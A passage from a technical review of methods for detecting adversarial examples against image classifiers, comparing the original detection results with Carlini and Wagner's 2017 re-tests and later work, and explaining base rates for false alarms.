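|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |

Every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations above the average clean image. On MNIST, the gap was more than ten billion standard deviations, which suggests something unusual about the clean digits.

They also tried to make adversarial images that would pass the detector. They repeated the search with an added penalty that grows without limit as an image's score approaches one standard deviation from the clean average. The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evading the detector appeared difficult, but accepted that future attacks might bypass it completely.

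The penalty made the search harder than necessary because it contains a logarithm that is undefined once the score is more than one standard deviation from the average. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about a third of clean images start outside that range. A real attacker would only need to keep the score below the detector's threshold, which could be much higher.

### The re-test of 2017

These detectors had all been tested on fairly weak attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples, including the two above. They ran the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks that were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate on clean images.

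They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A detector-unaware attacker knows the classifier and attacks it without knowing that a detector is in place. They call this the zero-knowledge attacker.
- An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector and all its parameters, and searches for images that fool both.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows which kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker has to work through a substitute trained on other images.

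The detector-unaware test is the easiest for a defence to pass. Carlini and Wagner ran it with their own targeted L2 attack because they considered FGSM and JSMA too weak to be informative. If a detector fails this test, an attacker who knows about it can use the same images. If it passes, the next step is to attack the classifier and detector together. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the detector-unaware attack fails and the joint attack succeeds, since a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

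The MMD test failed the easiest evaluation. It found no significant difference between clean digits and 100 adversarial ones, although 100 had been enough to detect JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it found no significant difference even with 10,000 images, the entire test set.

The distances explain much of this. A Gaussian kernel depends only on how far apart two images are. Suppose two clean digits are an L2 distance of 10 apart, so their squared distance is 100. If FGSM at ε = 0.275 changes one digit at right angles to the difference between them, it can add up to 59 to the squared distance. The new attack's average change on MNIST had an L2 size of 2.05, which would add only about 4. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.169 for one network. If two photographs are 20 apart, a change of that size raises the squared distance from 400 to about 400.03, which hardly affects any similarity score.

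Carlini and Wagner argue that if a test as powerful as MMD fails, other statistical tests will also fail unless they are significantly modified. That claim goes further than their result, because they tested one kernel on raw pixels, and another kernel or other features might still separate the two sets.

### Why the border of a digit gave the attack away

The PCA detector did catch the new attack on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels near the edges of the images. MNIST's creators centred each digit on a larger grid, so these pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set.

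This also explains the ten billion standard deviations. If a component has a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁵, whitening turns a shift of 0.04 into one of 40 trillion standard deviations. The detector was responding to faint grey that the attack had added to a border that should have been blank. This trace is real, but an attacker can avoid leaving it by not changing those pixels.

On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images, and they conclude that the detector is specific to MNIST. The original scores of 100% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10, which the border can't explain, probably came from larger changes to the images. FGSM moved every value by 10 grey levels. In a similar run of the repeated attack, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an L2 size of 0.43, or an RMS distortion of about 2 grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's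 average L2 size was 0.169, or about 0.8 grey levels. The detector can find noise of 10 grey levels in a photograph's least variable directions, but noise of less than one level is lost among the natural differences between photographs.

Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first k principal components. Because the components are orthogonal, changing the image along these k leaves the later coefficients, and therefore the detector's score, unchanged from the clean image. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failed searches had shown only that their own method couldn't find images that evade the detector.

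The restriction might still have forced attackers to make much larger changes. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a related defence, in which the classifier receives only the first components of each image. Fooling a simple fully connected network took nearly three times as much distortion with 25 components as with all 784. But fooling a convolutional network with no defence took even more distortion, and removing the later components did not make a convolutional network any harder to fool.

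### A better test of batches

Gao, Liu and colleagues replied in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and agreed that it fails. They attributed the failure to three mistakes in how researchers had used MMD, not to MMD itself.

The first problem is the kernel, which compares raw pixels uniformly and doesn't concentrate on where clean and adversarial images differ. The second is that nobody had tuned the kernel's bandwidth. The third is that the test assumes the suspect images are independent, although an attacker might make several from one photograph. Such dependence causes false alarms, so it can't explain why the test missed attacks. The dependence also seems weak. In the two dependent sets made for the study, the measured dependence was 13% to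 14% higher than for clean images at an ε of 20 grey levels, and only about 1% higher at 6.

Their new test takes each image's features from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on clean images. Its kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀)·s(x, y) + ε₀]·q(x, y)

Here s is the Gaussian similarity of the two images' features, q is the Gaussian similarity of their pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to FGSM's ε). The method splits the suspect batch in two. It uses one part to tune ε₀ and the bandwidths of both Gaussians so that the squared MMD is as large as possible relative to its standard deviation, then runs the test on the other part. If it used the same images for both steps, the kernel could fit chance differences and the p-value would be too low. To allow for dependence between images, the test replaces shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of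 the MMD by random numbers that are correlated from one image to the next.

With batches of 500 and changes of up to 8 grey levels, the new test had the highest detection rate of all the tests compared. It also worked when the features came from a different network from the one under attack. The comparison excluded two other feature-based tests because they rejected clean batches far more often than the intended 5%.

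Gao and colleagues have shown that clean and adversarial images can come from measurably different distributions, so the broad conclusion of 2017 about statistical tests was too strong. But their test relies on a network's features, so it doesn't show that the difference is easy to find in the pixels. An adversarial image is built to change a network's output, so a trace near that output is less surprising. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) saw a similar contrast in *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*. When they plotted 500 pairs of clean and attacked images in three dimensions, the two groups looked nearly identical in the plot based on pixels, while a network's internal features shifted much more. This is only an illustration, because such a plot can easily hide small differences.

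The changes in the new test may also have been larger than those in 2017. Gao and colleagues allowed each attack, including Carlini–Wagner, an L∞ size of between 6 and 20 grey levels, whereas the 2017 attack searched for the adversarial image nearest to the original.

They tried to evade their own test by altering images to lower its score while also fooling the classifier. Only 61.34% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and the test still caught the batches. But they attacked a version of the test with fixed parameters, arguing that an attacker can't target a kernel tuned on the suspect batch. An attacker who knows the procedure could tune a kernel on their own batch and then attack that kernel.

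Like the 2017 version, the test works on batches of images. This suits one use Gao and colleagues propose, checking that a newly acquired training set contains only natural images. It is less useful for a system that must accept or reject each image as it arrives.

### Borrowing from the search for hidden messages

Steganography hides messages in images by making tiny changes to the pixels, and steganalysis looks for those changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had compared a linear model's behaviour to "accidental steganography", so it was natural to try steganalysis on adversarial images.

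In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) used one of the oldest methods, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The four pixels that share a side with it each have a weight of ½, and the four at its corners each have a weight of −¼, so the weights add up to 1. In a flat area with a value of 100, the prediction is 4 × 50 − 4 × 25 = 100. If an attack has raised the centre pixel to 108, the error is 8. The detector averages the errors over the image, giving more weight to smooth areas, where predictions should be accurate.

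As printed, their formula sums signed prediction errors. With equal weights, these errors would cancel almost exactly, because raising a pixel's value also raises the predictions for its neighbours. The formula can therefore detect an attack only through the extra weight it gives to smooth areas.

They set the threshold at the highest score of any of 50,000 clean training digits, and no clean image exceeded it in their tests. They then used PGD to attack two networks on 10,000 MNIST digits at 50 values of ε. One network had ordinary training, and the other was trained on PGD images.

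| ε | Caught, ordinary network | Caught, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained network changed neighbouring pixels more uniformly, which made the altered values easier to predict. This is the effect of the correlation ρ in the formula above. At ε = 0.30, the detector went from catching every image to missing more than 95% of them, although only the network had changed.

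They suggest combining the two defences, because the trained network classifies most images correctly when the changes are small, and the detector catches most of them when the changes are large. The combination handled at least 96% of the attacked images at every ε. However, they didn't design any of the images to evade the detector, so the experiment doesn't support their claim that it is very hard to defeat both defences at once.

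Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, used far more statistics. Their smaller set, called SPAM, records how often one difference between neighbours follows another:

1. Compute the differences between adjacent pixels in eight directions, and keep those between −3 and 3, which gives seven possible values.
2. For each direction, estimate the probability of each value given the two differences before it. This gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 numbers.
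3. Average the four horizontal and vertical directions, and separately the four diagonal ones, which leaves 686 numbers.
4. Train a classifier to separate clean from adversarial images using these numbers.

In clear sky, two differences of 0 between neighbouring pixels are usually followed by a third. If the signs of FGSM's changes were independent from pixel to pixel, a step of 8 grey levels would leave half of the differences unchanged and shift the other half by 16, far outside the range from −3 to 3. The larger feature set, the Spatial Rich Model, uses 45 pixel predictors and has 34,671 features.

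Liu and colleagues also give more weight to the pixels that an attack is likely to change, which they identify by the size of the gradient at each pixel. That makes sense for attacks that change some pixels more than others, but not for FGSM. They train a separate detector for each attack and suggest running several at once, since a defender won't know which attack to expect.

Because their detector isn't a neural network, they argue that attackers can't use the methods that defeat neural detectors directly. But an attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient to make changes that are hard to detect. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, took the idea from steganography, where each pixel has a cost that reflects how easily an analyst could detect a change there. One of their costs is

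ℓ² / σ²

where ℓ is the change in grey levels and σ² is the estimated variance of the noise at that pixel. A change of 4 costs 16 where the variance is 1, but only 0.026 where it is 625. The measure resembles the one that Luo and colleagues had proposed for hiding changes from viewers, because texture hides a change from both people and statistical tests.

Their method starts from an image that another attack has made. For each pixel, they consider a few whole-number changes close to the attack's original value, and choose those that minimise the total cost while the classifier still gives a wrong label. With the cost above, the best change is proportional to the pixel's gradient times its variance, so the changes end up in textured areas that affect the classifier's output. Another of their schemes cuts the cost of a change to a ninth if it has the same sign as the changes around it. This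 makes neighbouring pixels change together, which removes the differences that the simplest detectors measure.

Bonnet and colleagues tested both attack and defence on ImageNet photographs. They used a modern neural steganalyser and criticised earlier work for using rudimentary or outdated ones. They conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than steganalysis helps the defender.

### Frequencies and gradient energy

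A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to patterns that alternate at every pixel. The power spectrum records the strength of each wave. Photographs have most of their power in the slow waves, while independent noise spreads its power evenly, so noise stands out most among the fast waves.

If we ignore the image's edges, the sum of squared neighbour differences in one direction is a weighted sum of the powers in this spectrum. Each wave's power is multiplied by 2 − 2cos ω, where ω is the change in the wave's phase from one pixel to the next. This weight is 0 for a constant image and 4 for a wave that changes sign at every pixel. A detector given the full spectrum can learn which frequencies an attack affects instead of using these fixed weights. This helps because adversarial examples are not only a high-frequency phenomenon, as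 *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) notes from earlier work.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes a simple detector of this kind. It computes the power spectrum of each colour channel and joins the three into one list, which has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. It then trains a standard classifier, such as logistic regression, on the lists from clean and attacked images.

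Detectors based on the image's spectrum work well against FGSM and its relatives, but not against attacks that make smaller changes. *SpectralDefense* (2021) found clear traces of FGSM, repeated FGSM and PGD in the image's own spectrum, but needed the spectra of the network's internal feature maps to catch DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. It left open how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) combined the spectrum with the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. Its detector was 99% accurate for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 50% accurate for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing if half the images were clean. The attacks may not account for the whole drop, because the images changed too.

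A recent detector uses an idea very close to the 2015 remark about neighbouring pixels. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, divides an image's gradient energy by the sum of its squared pixel values. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness across the image, not the gradient of a network's loss, and its energy is a weighted sum of squares. The division cancels any change in contrast that multiplies every pixel by the same number. The method needs no training or access to the classifier.

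At an ε of 16 grey levels, FGSM raised this ratio to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on how precisely the program estimated the gradient, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left the ratio within 1% of its clean value, so the ratio depends on how abruptly the change varies between neighbouring pixels, not only on its size. PGD made the network almost completely confident in its wrong answer, yet left less than half as large a trace as FGSM, probably because it did not have to move every pixel by the full 16 levels.

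These figures all come from one photograph of peppers and one classifier. Corbino recommends setting the threshold from a collection of clean images, but gives no ratios for other photographs and no false alarm rate. A clean picture of grass or gravel could easily have a ratio twice that of smooth-skinned peppers, and a threshold low enough to catch PGD on the peppers would then flag it. Corbino also expects that an attacker who knows about the detector could bring the ratio close to its clean value, but would then fool the classifier less often or have to make larger changes.

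## Detectors that learn from attacked images or watch the network

The detectors in the previous section use statistics that a person chose, such as the difference between neighbouring pixels. A defender can instead train a model to learn what separates attacked images from clean ones, or look at how the classifier responds to an image. Carlini and Wagner re-tested six detectors of these kinds in 2017 with their own, stronger attack.

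### An extra class for attacked images

Grosse and colleagues gave their MNIST classifier an eleventh label for adversarial images. They trained an ordinary network on the digits, attacked its training images, and then trained a new network on both clean and attacked images. Attacked images made up a third of each training batch and carried the new label. The new network takes only pixels as input, and it classifies digits and detects attacks in a single pass.

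The extra label slightly reduced accuracy. The ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 98.0% to 98.8% for the new networks. The new networks also flagged about 0.5% of clean digits as adversarial.

A network trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.275 flagged 99.78% of new FGSM images at ε = 0.2, and more at every larger ε. A network trained on JSMA images flagged 83.76% of new JSMA images and misclassified nearly all the rest.

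Grosse and colleagues made these test images by attacking the new network itself. For JSMA, they always targeted a digit and never the outlier label, which makes the attacks harder to detect than ordinary ones. They also made JSMA images on a second network without the extra label, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. The new network flagged 97% of those images and misclassified only 2.7%. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that their rebuilt version of the detector caught nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA images.

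Testing each network on the attack it had not trained on gave very different results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | FGSM, ε = 0.28 | 99.91% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | JSMA | 9.63% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.76% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 77.16% |

The network trained on FGSM images missed and misclassified the other 90.37% of JSMA images. Perhaps it had learned to detect the faint grey that FGSM leaves in a digit's background, which JSMA images don't contain.

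Training on JSMA carried over much better, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that a defender may not need to know the attack in advance. They can't explain why the training carries over in only one direction. They report that the network trained on JSMA often gave the outlier label to clean digits it would otherwise have misread as another digit, while the network trained on FGSM did not. They suggest that JSMA images lie between the classes, near ambiguous clean digits, and that FGSM images lie in a separate region.

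### A separate classifier and the ε it trained on

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a second network to sort images into clean and adversarial. A defender can put this detector in front of any classifier without retraining the classifier. The detector was at least 99% accurate on both clean and FGSM images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

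Gong and colleagues found that the detector caught either almost every image from an attack or almost none. A detector trained on FGSM missed JSMA images, and one trained on JSMA missed FGSM images. The second result contradicts Grosse and colleagues, whose JSMA-trained network caught most FGSM images. Gong and colleagues give no figures for these tests, so it's hard to tell where the difference comes from. Training the detector on both attacks raised its accuracy above 99% on each.

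The detector's performance also depended on the ε used in training. Gong and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 0.03 and tested it at other values. The grey levels below assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε in the test | Grey levels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.30% |

The false alarm rate was 0.04%, so at ε = 0.01 the detector missed almost every attack. Changes this faint still matter because they made Inception v3 misclassify most photographs and people were also more likely to miss them. At least half the viewers of the panda did not notice them.

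Gong and colleagues infer that the images from a small ε are a superset of those from a larger one. A threshold explains the result more simply. If neighbouring signs are independent, FGSM adds 2ε² to the expected squared difference between neighbouring pixels. With ε converted to grey levels, that is 117 at ε = 0.03 and 13 at ε = 0.01. A detector that had learned to flag smooth areas where the squared difference is more than 60 above normal would catch every attacked training image at ε = 0.03 and every stronger attack, but miss the attack at ε = 0.01. Training would not lower the threshold, because every attacked image in the training set had an expected increase of at least 117.

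The outlier class was less fragile at a small ε, partly because the network could still correctly classify many of the images it failed to flag. Grosse and colleagues made FGSM images using an ordinary network at ε = 0.1, well below the 0.275 used in training. The protected network flagged only 55.72% of them but correctly classified another 42.67%, so only 1.61% fooled it. Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the images their detector missed at ε = 0.01 also fooled the classifier.

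One remedy is to train on a mixture of ε values, as Kurakin and colleagues did in adversarial training. Another is to train on faint changes, if the detector can learn them.

### Both designs against the stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner re-tested both designs after training them on images from their own, stronger attack. The results therefore show whether the designs can learn to recognise that attack, but not whether a detector trained on FGSM or JSMA images would recognise it.

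They could on MNIST, where the outlier class caught 98.5% of the new images and the network classified half of the remaining 1.5% correctly. The separate classifier was 98% accurate. Both designs also caught targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones. The networks may have learned to detect faint grey in the blank border around the digits, which is how the PCA detector caught this attack, but Carlini and Wagner did not check.

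On CIFAR-10, the detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the attacks. Random flagging at that false alarm rate would catch 40% of attacks, so the detector did better than chance but would be useless in practice. Carlini and Wagner write that neither design was claimed to work on CIFAR-10. This is wrong about Gong and colleagues, who report accuracies of 99% on clean and 100% on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

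Smaller changes at least partly explain this fall. FGSM at ε = 0.03 changes a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.03 × 55.4 = 1.66 in L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by an average of 0.169 on one CIFAR-10 network, about a tenth of that maximum.

### A detector attached to an inner layer

A detector can also take the classifier's internal activations as input. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers. They trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights, made one adversarial image for each training image, and trained the small network to distinguish the adversarial images from the originals.

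On CIFAR-10, the detector usually worked best at a middle layer, where the network has already extracted some abstract features but keeps the full resolution of the image. For DeepFool, a later layer worked better.

Metzen and colleagues tested fainter changes than Grosse and Gong had used. On CIFAR-10, they ran FGSM and a repeated version at limits of 1 to 4 grey levels, along with DeepFool and a repeated attack with an L2 limit. They measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% on every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% on every attack that reduced it below 10%.

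They ran the same tests on ten ImageNet classes. Detection accuracy was at least 85% for every attack but one. The exception was a repeated attack with an L2 limit of 400 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about one grey level per value on a 224×224 photograph. The detector trained on this attack did no better than chance, but one trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 reached 78% on the fainter images. The fainter changes must therefore have left a detectable trace, even though the detector trained on them didn't learn to recognise it.

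This was an exception. Detectors usually worked at a larger ε than the one they were trained at, but did poorly at a smaller one. So Gong and colleagues' result at ε = 0.01 was not unique to their network.

Carry-over from one attack to another depended on which attack the detector had trained on. These are accuracies on the ten ImageNet classes:

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on DeepFool (L∞) |
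|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 89% |
| Repeated FGSM | 84% | 89% |
| Repeated attack, L2 limit | 66% | 87% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 61% | 81% |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 80% | 91% |

Training detectors on DeepFool didn't make them worse at detecting FGSM and made them much better at detecting other attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did badly on other attacks, and those trained on repeated FGSM generalized better. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't support the simple rule, suggested by the first result, that a defender should train on the strongest attack available.

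Metzen and colleagues did not test JSMA. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector on CIFAR-10 and reported that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images would be (81 + 72)/2 = 76.5%. They found training very difficult and tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights, so a better version may exist. The failure at one grey level on ImageNet suggests the same difficulty.

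Carlini and Wagner conclude from the drop that weak attacks give a "biased view" of a defence. *SafetyNet* (2017) also reports that attacks absent from the training set easily fooled Metzen and colleagues' detector. The paper proposes a rival detector based on patterns of active and inactive units.

### A cascade built on L-BFGS images

Detectors were usually tested against FGSM and JSMA, but Li and Li (2016) used L-BFGS in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. They found that faster attacks fooled ImageNet networks less completely and with lower confidence.

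Li and Li first looked at what the attack did inside VGG-16, an ImageNet network. In the first fully connected layer, attacked photographs varied less than clean ones along the first principal components and more along the last ones. A classifier that used the last components separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the network's output, so an attacker could remove the trace and still get the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the PCA detector that works on pixels in much the same way.

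Li and Li also found that the attack made the network's raw scores, or logits, unusually low. Clean photographs had on average about one class with a logit above 20, while attacked ones had only 0.01. The network still gave the wrong label a probability of over 90%, because the other logits had dropped even further and softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, a logit of 12 when all the others are 2 gives the same probability as a logit of 22 when all the others are 12.

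Some of these differences appear only across many images, so Li and Li looked for a way to get many measurements from one image. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, and they treated the grid as a sample. Their detector works like this:

1. For each filter in a layer, record the smallest and largest values and the three quartiles. Also record the average size of the layer's principal component coefficients over all positions.
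2. Train a linear classifier on these statistics for the first layer. Clear any image that it confidently labels clean.
3. Pass the remaining images to the next layer's classifier, which also uses the statistics from earlier layers.
4. Flag an image only if no layer clears it.

This arrangement, called a cascade, suits a task in which most clean images are easy to recognise. In early tests on VGG-16, the first layer cleared more than 80% of clean photographs and no attacked ones. The full cascade was 83.4% accurate with AlexNet and 90.7% with VGG-16. If each of AlexNet's five stages passes on 97% of the attacked images that reach it, about 86% (0.97⁵) reach the end and are caught, consistent with the claimed detection rate of more than 85%.

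The detector trained on L-BFGS was also 97.3% accurate on images produced by an evolutionary algorithm. This isn't strong evidence that it would recognise other attacks, because the evolved images look nothing like photographs and a person would reject them at a glance. A version retrained on DeepFool images still had an area under the ROC curve above 90%.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the design on their own attack. They describe the original first stage as having an 80% detection rate with no false alarms, but the 80% is the share of clean photographs that the stage cleared. In their re-test, the first stage had a true positive rate of 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Whether "positive" means attacked or clean makes little difference. If it means clean, the detection rate on MNIST is 63%, with 38% false alarms.

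They also report that the whole cascade had false alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. But they describe a cascade that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, while Li and Li's accepts an image as soon as one stage clears it. Suppose five independent stages each catch 62% of attacks and wrongly suspect 37% of clean images:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
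| Flag if any stage suspects the image | 99% | 90% |
| Flag only if every stage suspects it | 9% | 0.7% |

The very high false alarm rates therefore come largely from the rule. With Li and Li's rule, the same weak stages would miss most attacks instead, so the design needs better stages to work with either rule.

The stronger attack may not be the only reason those stages were weak, because the data also changed. Li and Li used large photographs, and the first layer of VGG-16 gives each filter 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions. An MNIST digit gives at most 784, so its extremes and quartiles are much noisier. Carlini and Wagner defend the switch of dataset on the grounds that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. That allows an attack to make smaller changes to an image, but it doesn't show that these statistics would fail on photographs.

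### Density and dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two measurements of how the classifier responds to an image.

The first, a density estimate, uses the outputs of the last hidden layer, written h(x) for an image x. If the classifier gives x the label t, the detector compares h(x) with the outputs for all the training images of class t:

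density(x) = the average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²) over the training images s of class t

With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.02. A picture of a dog that the network calls a truck may lie far from the outputs for real trucks, which would give it a low density. (Carlini and Wagner's version of the formula lacks the minus sign, and would give the highest scores to the most distant images.)

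The second measurement uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Leaving dropout on after training makes the network's answers vary from run to run. The detector runs the network L times on the same image, and Carlini and Wagner calculate its uncertainty from the probabilities F:

U(x) = the average of ‖F‖² − ‖the average of F‖²

If all the runs agree, U is 0. If 29 of 30 runs give one label a probability of 1 and the last gives another label a probability of 1, U is 1 − (0.934 + 0.001) ≈ 0.064. Carlini and Wagner set the threshold at 0.02, so one such run in 30 is enough to flag an image.

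According to the code released with the paper, *detecting adversarial samples*, the original detector combines the two measurements by fitting a logistic regression to the density and uncertainty of clean, noisy and adversarial images. The noise has the same average L2 size as the attack. Feinman and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 85% to 93% on several image sets, counting both clean and noisy images as harmless. This test is harder than the ones most detectors were given, because a detector that responded to any added noise would flag the noisy images too.

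Carlini and Wagner tested the two measurements separately. The density estimate detected their attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a *higher* density than the originals. The adversarial image was usually closer to the class it was wrongly assigned than the original was to its correct class. A detector could in principle flag unusually high densities instead, but it has no original to compare with, and density varies a good deal among clean images.

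Dropout worked much better. It caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST with fewer than 1% false alarms. Against the stronger attack it still caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where most of the other detectors had failed. Carlini and Wagner give no false alarm rates for the last two figures.

One possible reason is that the stronger attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance inside the network can push the image back across. Smaller changes are harder to detect from the pixels, but an attack that stops early is easier for this detector to catch. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST, where the stronger attack was harder to catch than FGSM, even though FGSM often lands well beyond the boundary.

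### Squeezing the image

Feature squeezing also runs the classifier more than once, but alters the image instead of the network. The detector makes a simplified copy, with fewer grey levels or with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbourhood. It flags the image if the classifier's probabilities for the two versions differ too much.

MNIST shows why the method needs more than one kind of simplification. At ε = 0.25, FGSM can raise a black pixel to 0.25 or lower a white one to 0.75. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes both changes, so the classifier's answer should switch back to the correct digit and reveal the attack. JSMA's specks are fully white, so rounding leaves them unchanged. Replacing each pixel with the median of the 3×3 square around it removes isolated specks, since the other eight values are black.

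Li and Li provide some evidence for photographs, though they wanted to repair attacked images, not detect them. They replaced each pixel of their L-BFGS images with the average of a 3×3 square. The correct label was then among the network's five most likely labels 73.0% of the time, compared with almost never before filtering and 86.5% for unaltered photographs. A 5×5 square did worse, at 68.0%, presumably because it blurred the picture more. They give no score for filtered clean photographs, which a defender would need to estimate the false alarm rate.

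Gong and colleagues report that image transformations worked poorly as a defence on low-resolution images such as MNIST. Transformations may also be less effective against FGSM than against attacks that make smaller changes. In Kurakin and colleagues' test with printed photographs, FGSM images regained their correct label far less often than images from an iterative attack. If other transformations have a similar effect, squeezing would miss more FGSM images than images from the subtler attacks, the reverse of what happened with most trained detectors.

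Serban and colleagues list 14 detection methods and mark 13 of them as defeated, including feature squeezing. Their table does not separate attacks that ignored the detector from attacks designed to get past it.

### What the detectors had learned

The re-test covers six of these designs. Percentages are detection rates unless the table states otherwise, and "FA" stands for false alarms.

| Design | Earlier attacks | Stronger attack, MNIST | Stronger attack, CIFAR-10 |
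|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | FGSM over 99.7%, JSMA 83.76% (MNIST) | 98.5% | 70% at 40% FA |
| Separate classifier | FGSM at least 99% | 98% | 70% at 40% FA |
| Inner-layer detector | FGSM and JSMA 99% (CIFAR-10) | no figure | 81% at 28% FA |
| Cascade, first stage | L-BFGS: cleared 80% of clean photographs without error (ImageNet) | 62% at 37% FA | 56% at 40% FA |
| Density | no separate figure | detected, no figure | failed |
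| Dropout | FGSM and JSMA 96% at under 1% FA (MNIST) | 75% | 95% |

Carlini and Wagner retrained the first two designs and the cascade on their own attack, so the poor scores on CIFAR-10 did not come from training only on older attacks. Even after training on thousands of examples, these designs could not reliably separate the new images from clean ones.

Most of the evidence that detectors had learned the marks of particular attacks comes from the original papers. A network that caught 99.9% of FGSM images caught fewer than 10% of JSMA images. A detector with almost perfect results at ε = 0.03 missed nearly all attacked images at ε = 0.01. These images all meet the same definition of an adversarial example, so a detector that had found a property common to all of them should not have failed so completely on some.

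Metzen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both the successes and the failures. Many different perturbations could fool a classifier on a given image, and an attack produces one of them by a fixed procedure. FGSM, for example, always takes equal steps along the signs of the gradient. If the perturbations follow a similar pattern from image to image, a detector can learn that pattern, and it will recognise another attack only as far as that attack's perturbations follow a similar one. Metzen and colleagues expect attacks with effective randomisation to be harder to detect, because their perturbations would be less regular.

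Dropout depends less on such habits. It applies a threshold to the classifier's own uncertainty, and Carlini and Wagner used it without training a network on attacked images. That may be why it was the only one of the six detectors to catch most of the stronger attack's images on both image sets without a reported high rate of false alarms, although a single re-test on two sets of small images can't establish the reason.

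## What a detection rate does and does not show

The dropout detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST, with a false alarm rate below 1%. A defender can't judge from these two percentages alone how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on what share of the incoming images are attacks.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images would flag 96 attacks and 999 clean images, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. When the inner-layer detector was re-tested on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. At those rates, it would flag 81 attacks and 27,972 clean images, and about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

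If a share p of all images are attacks, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

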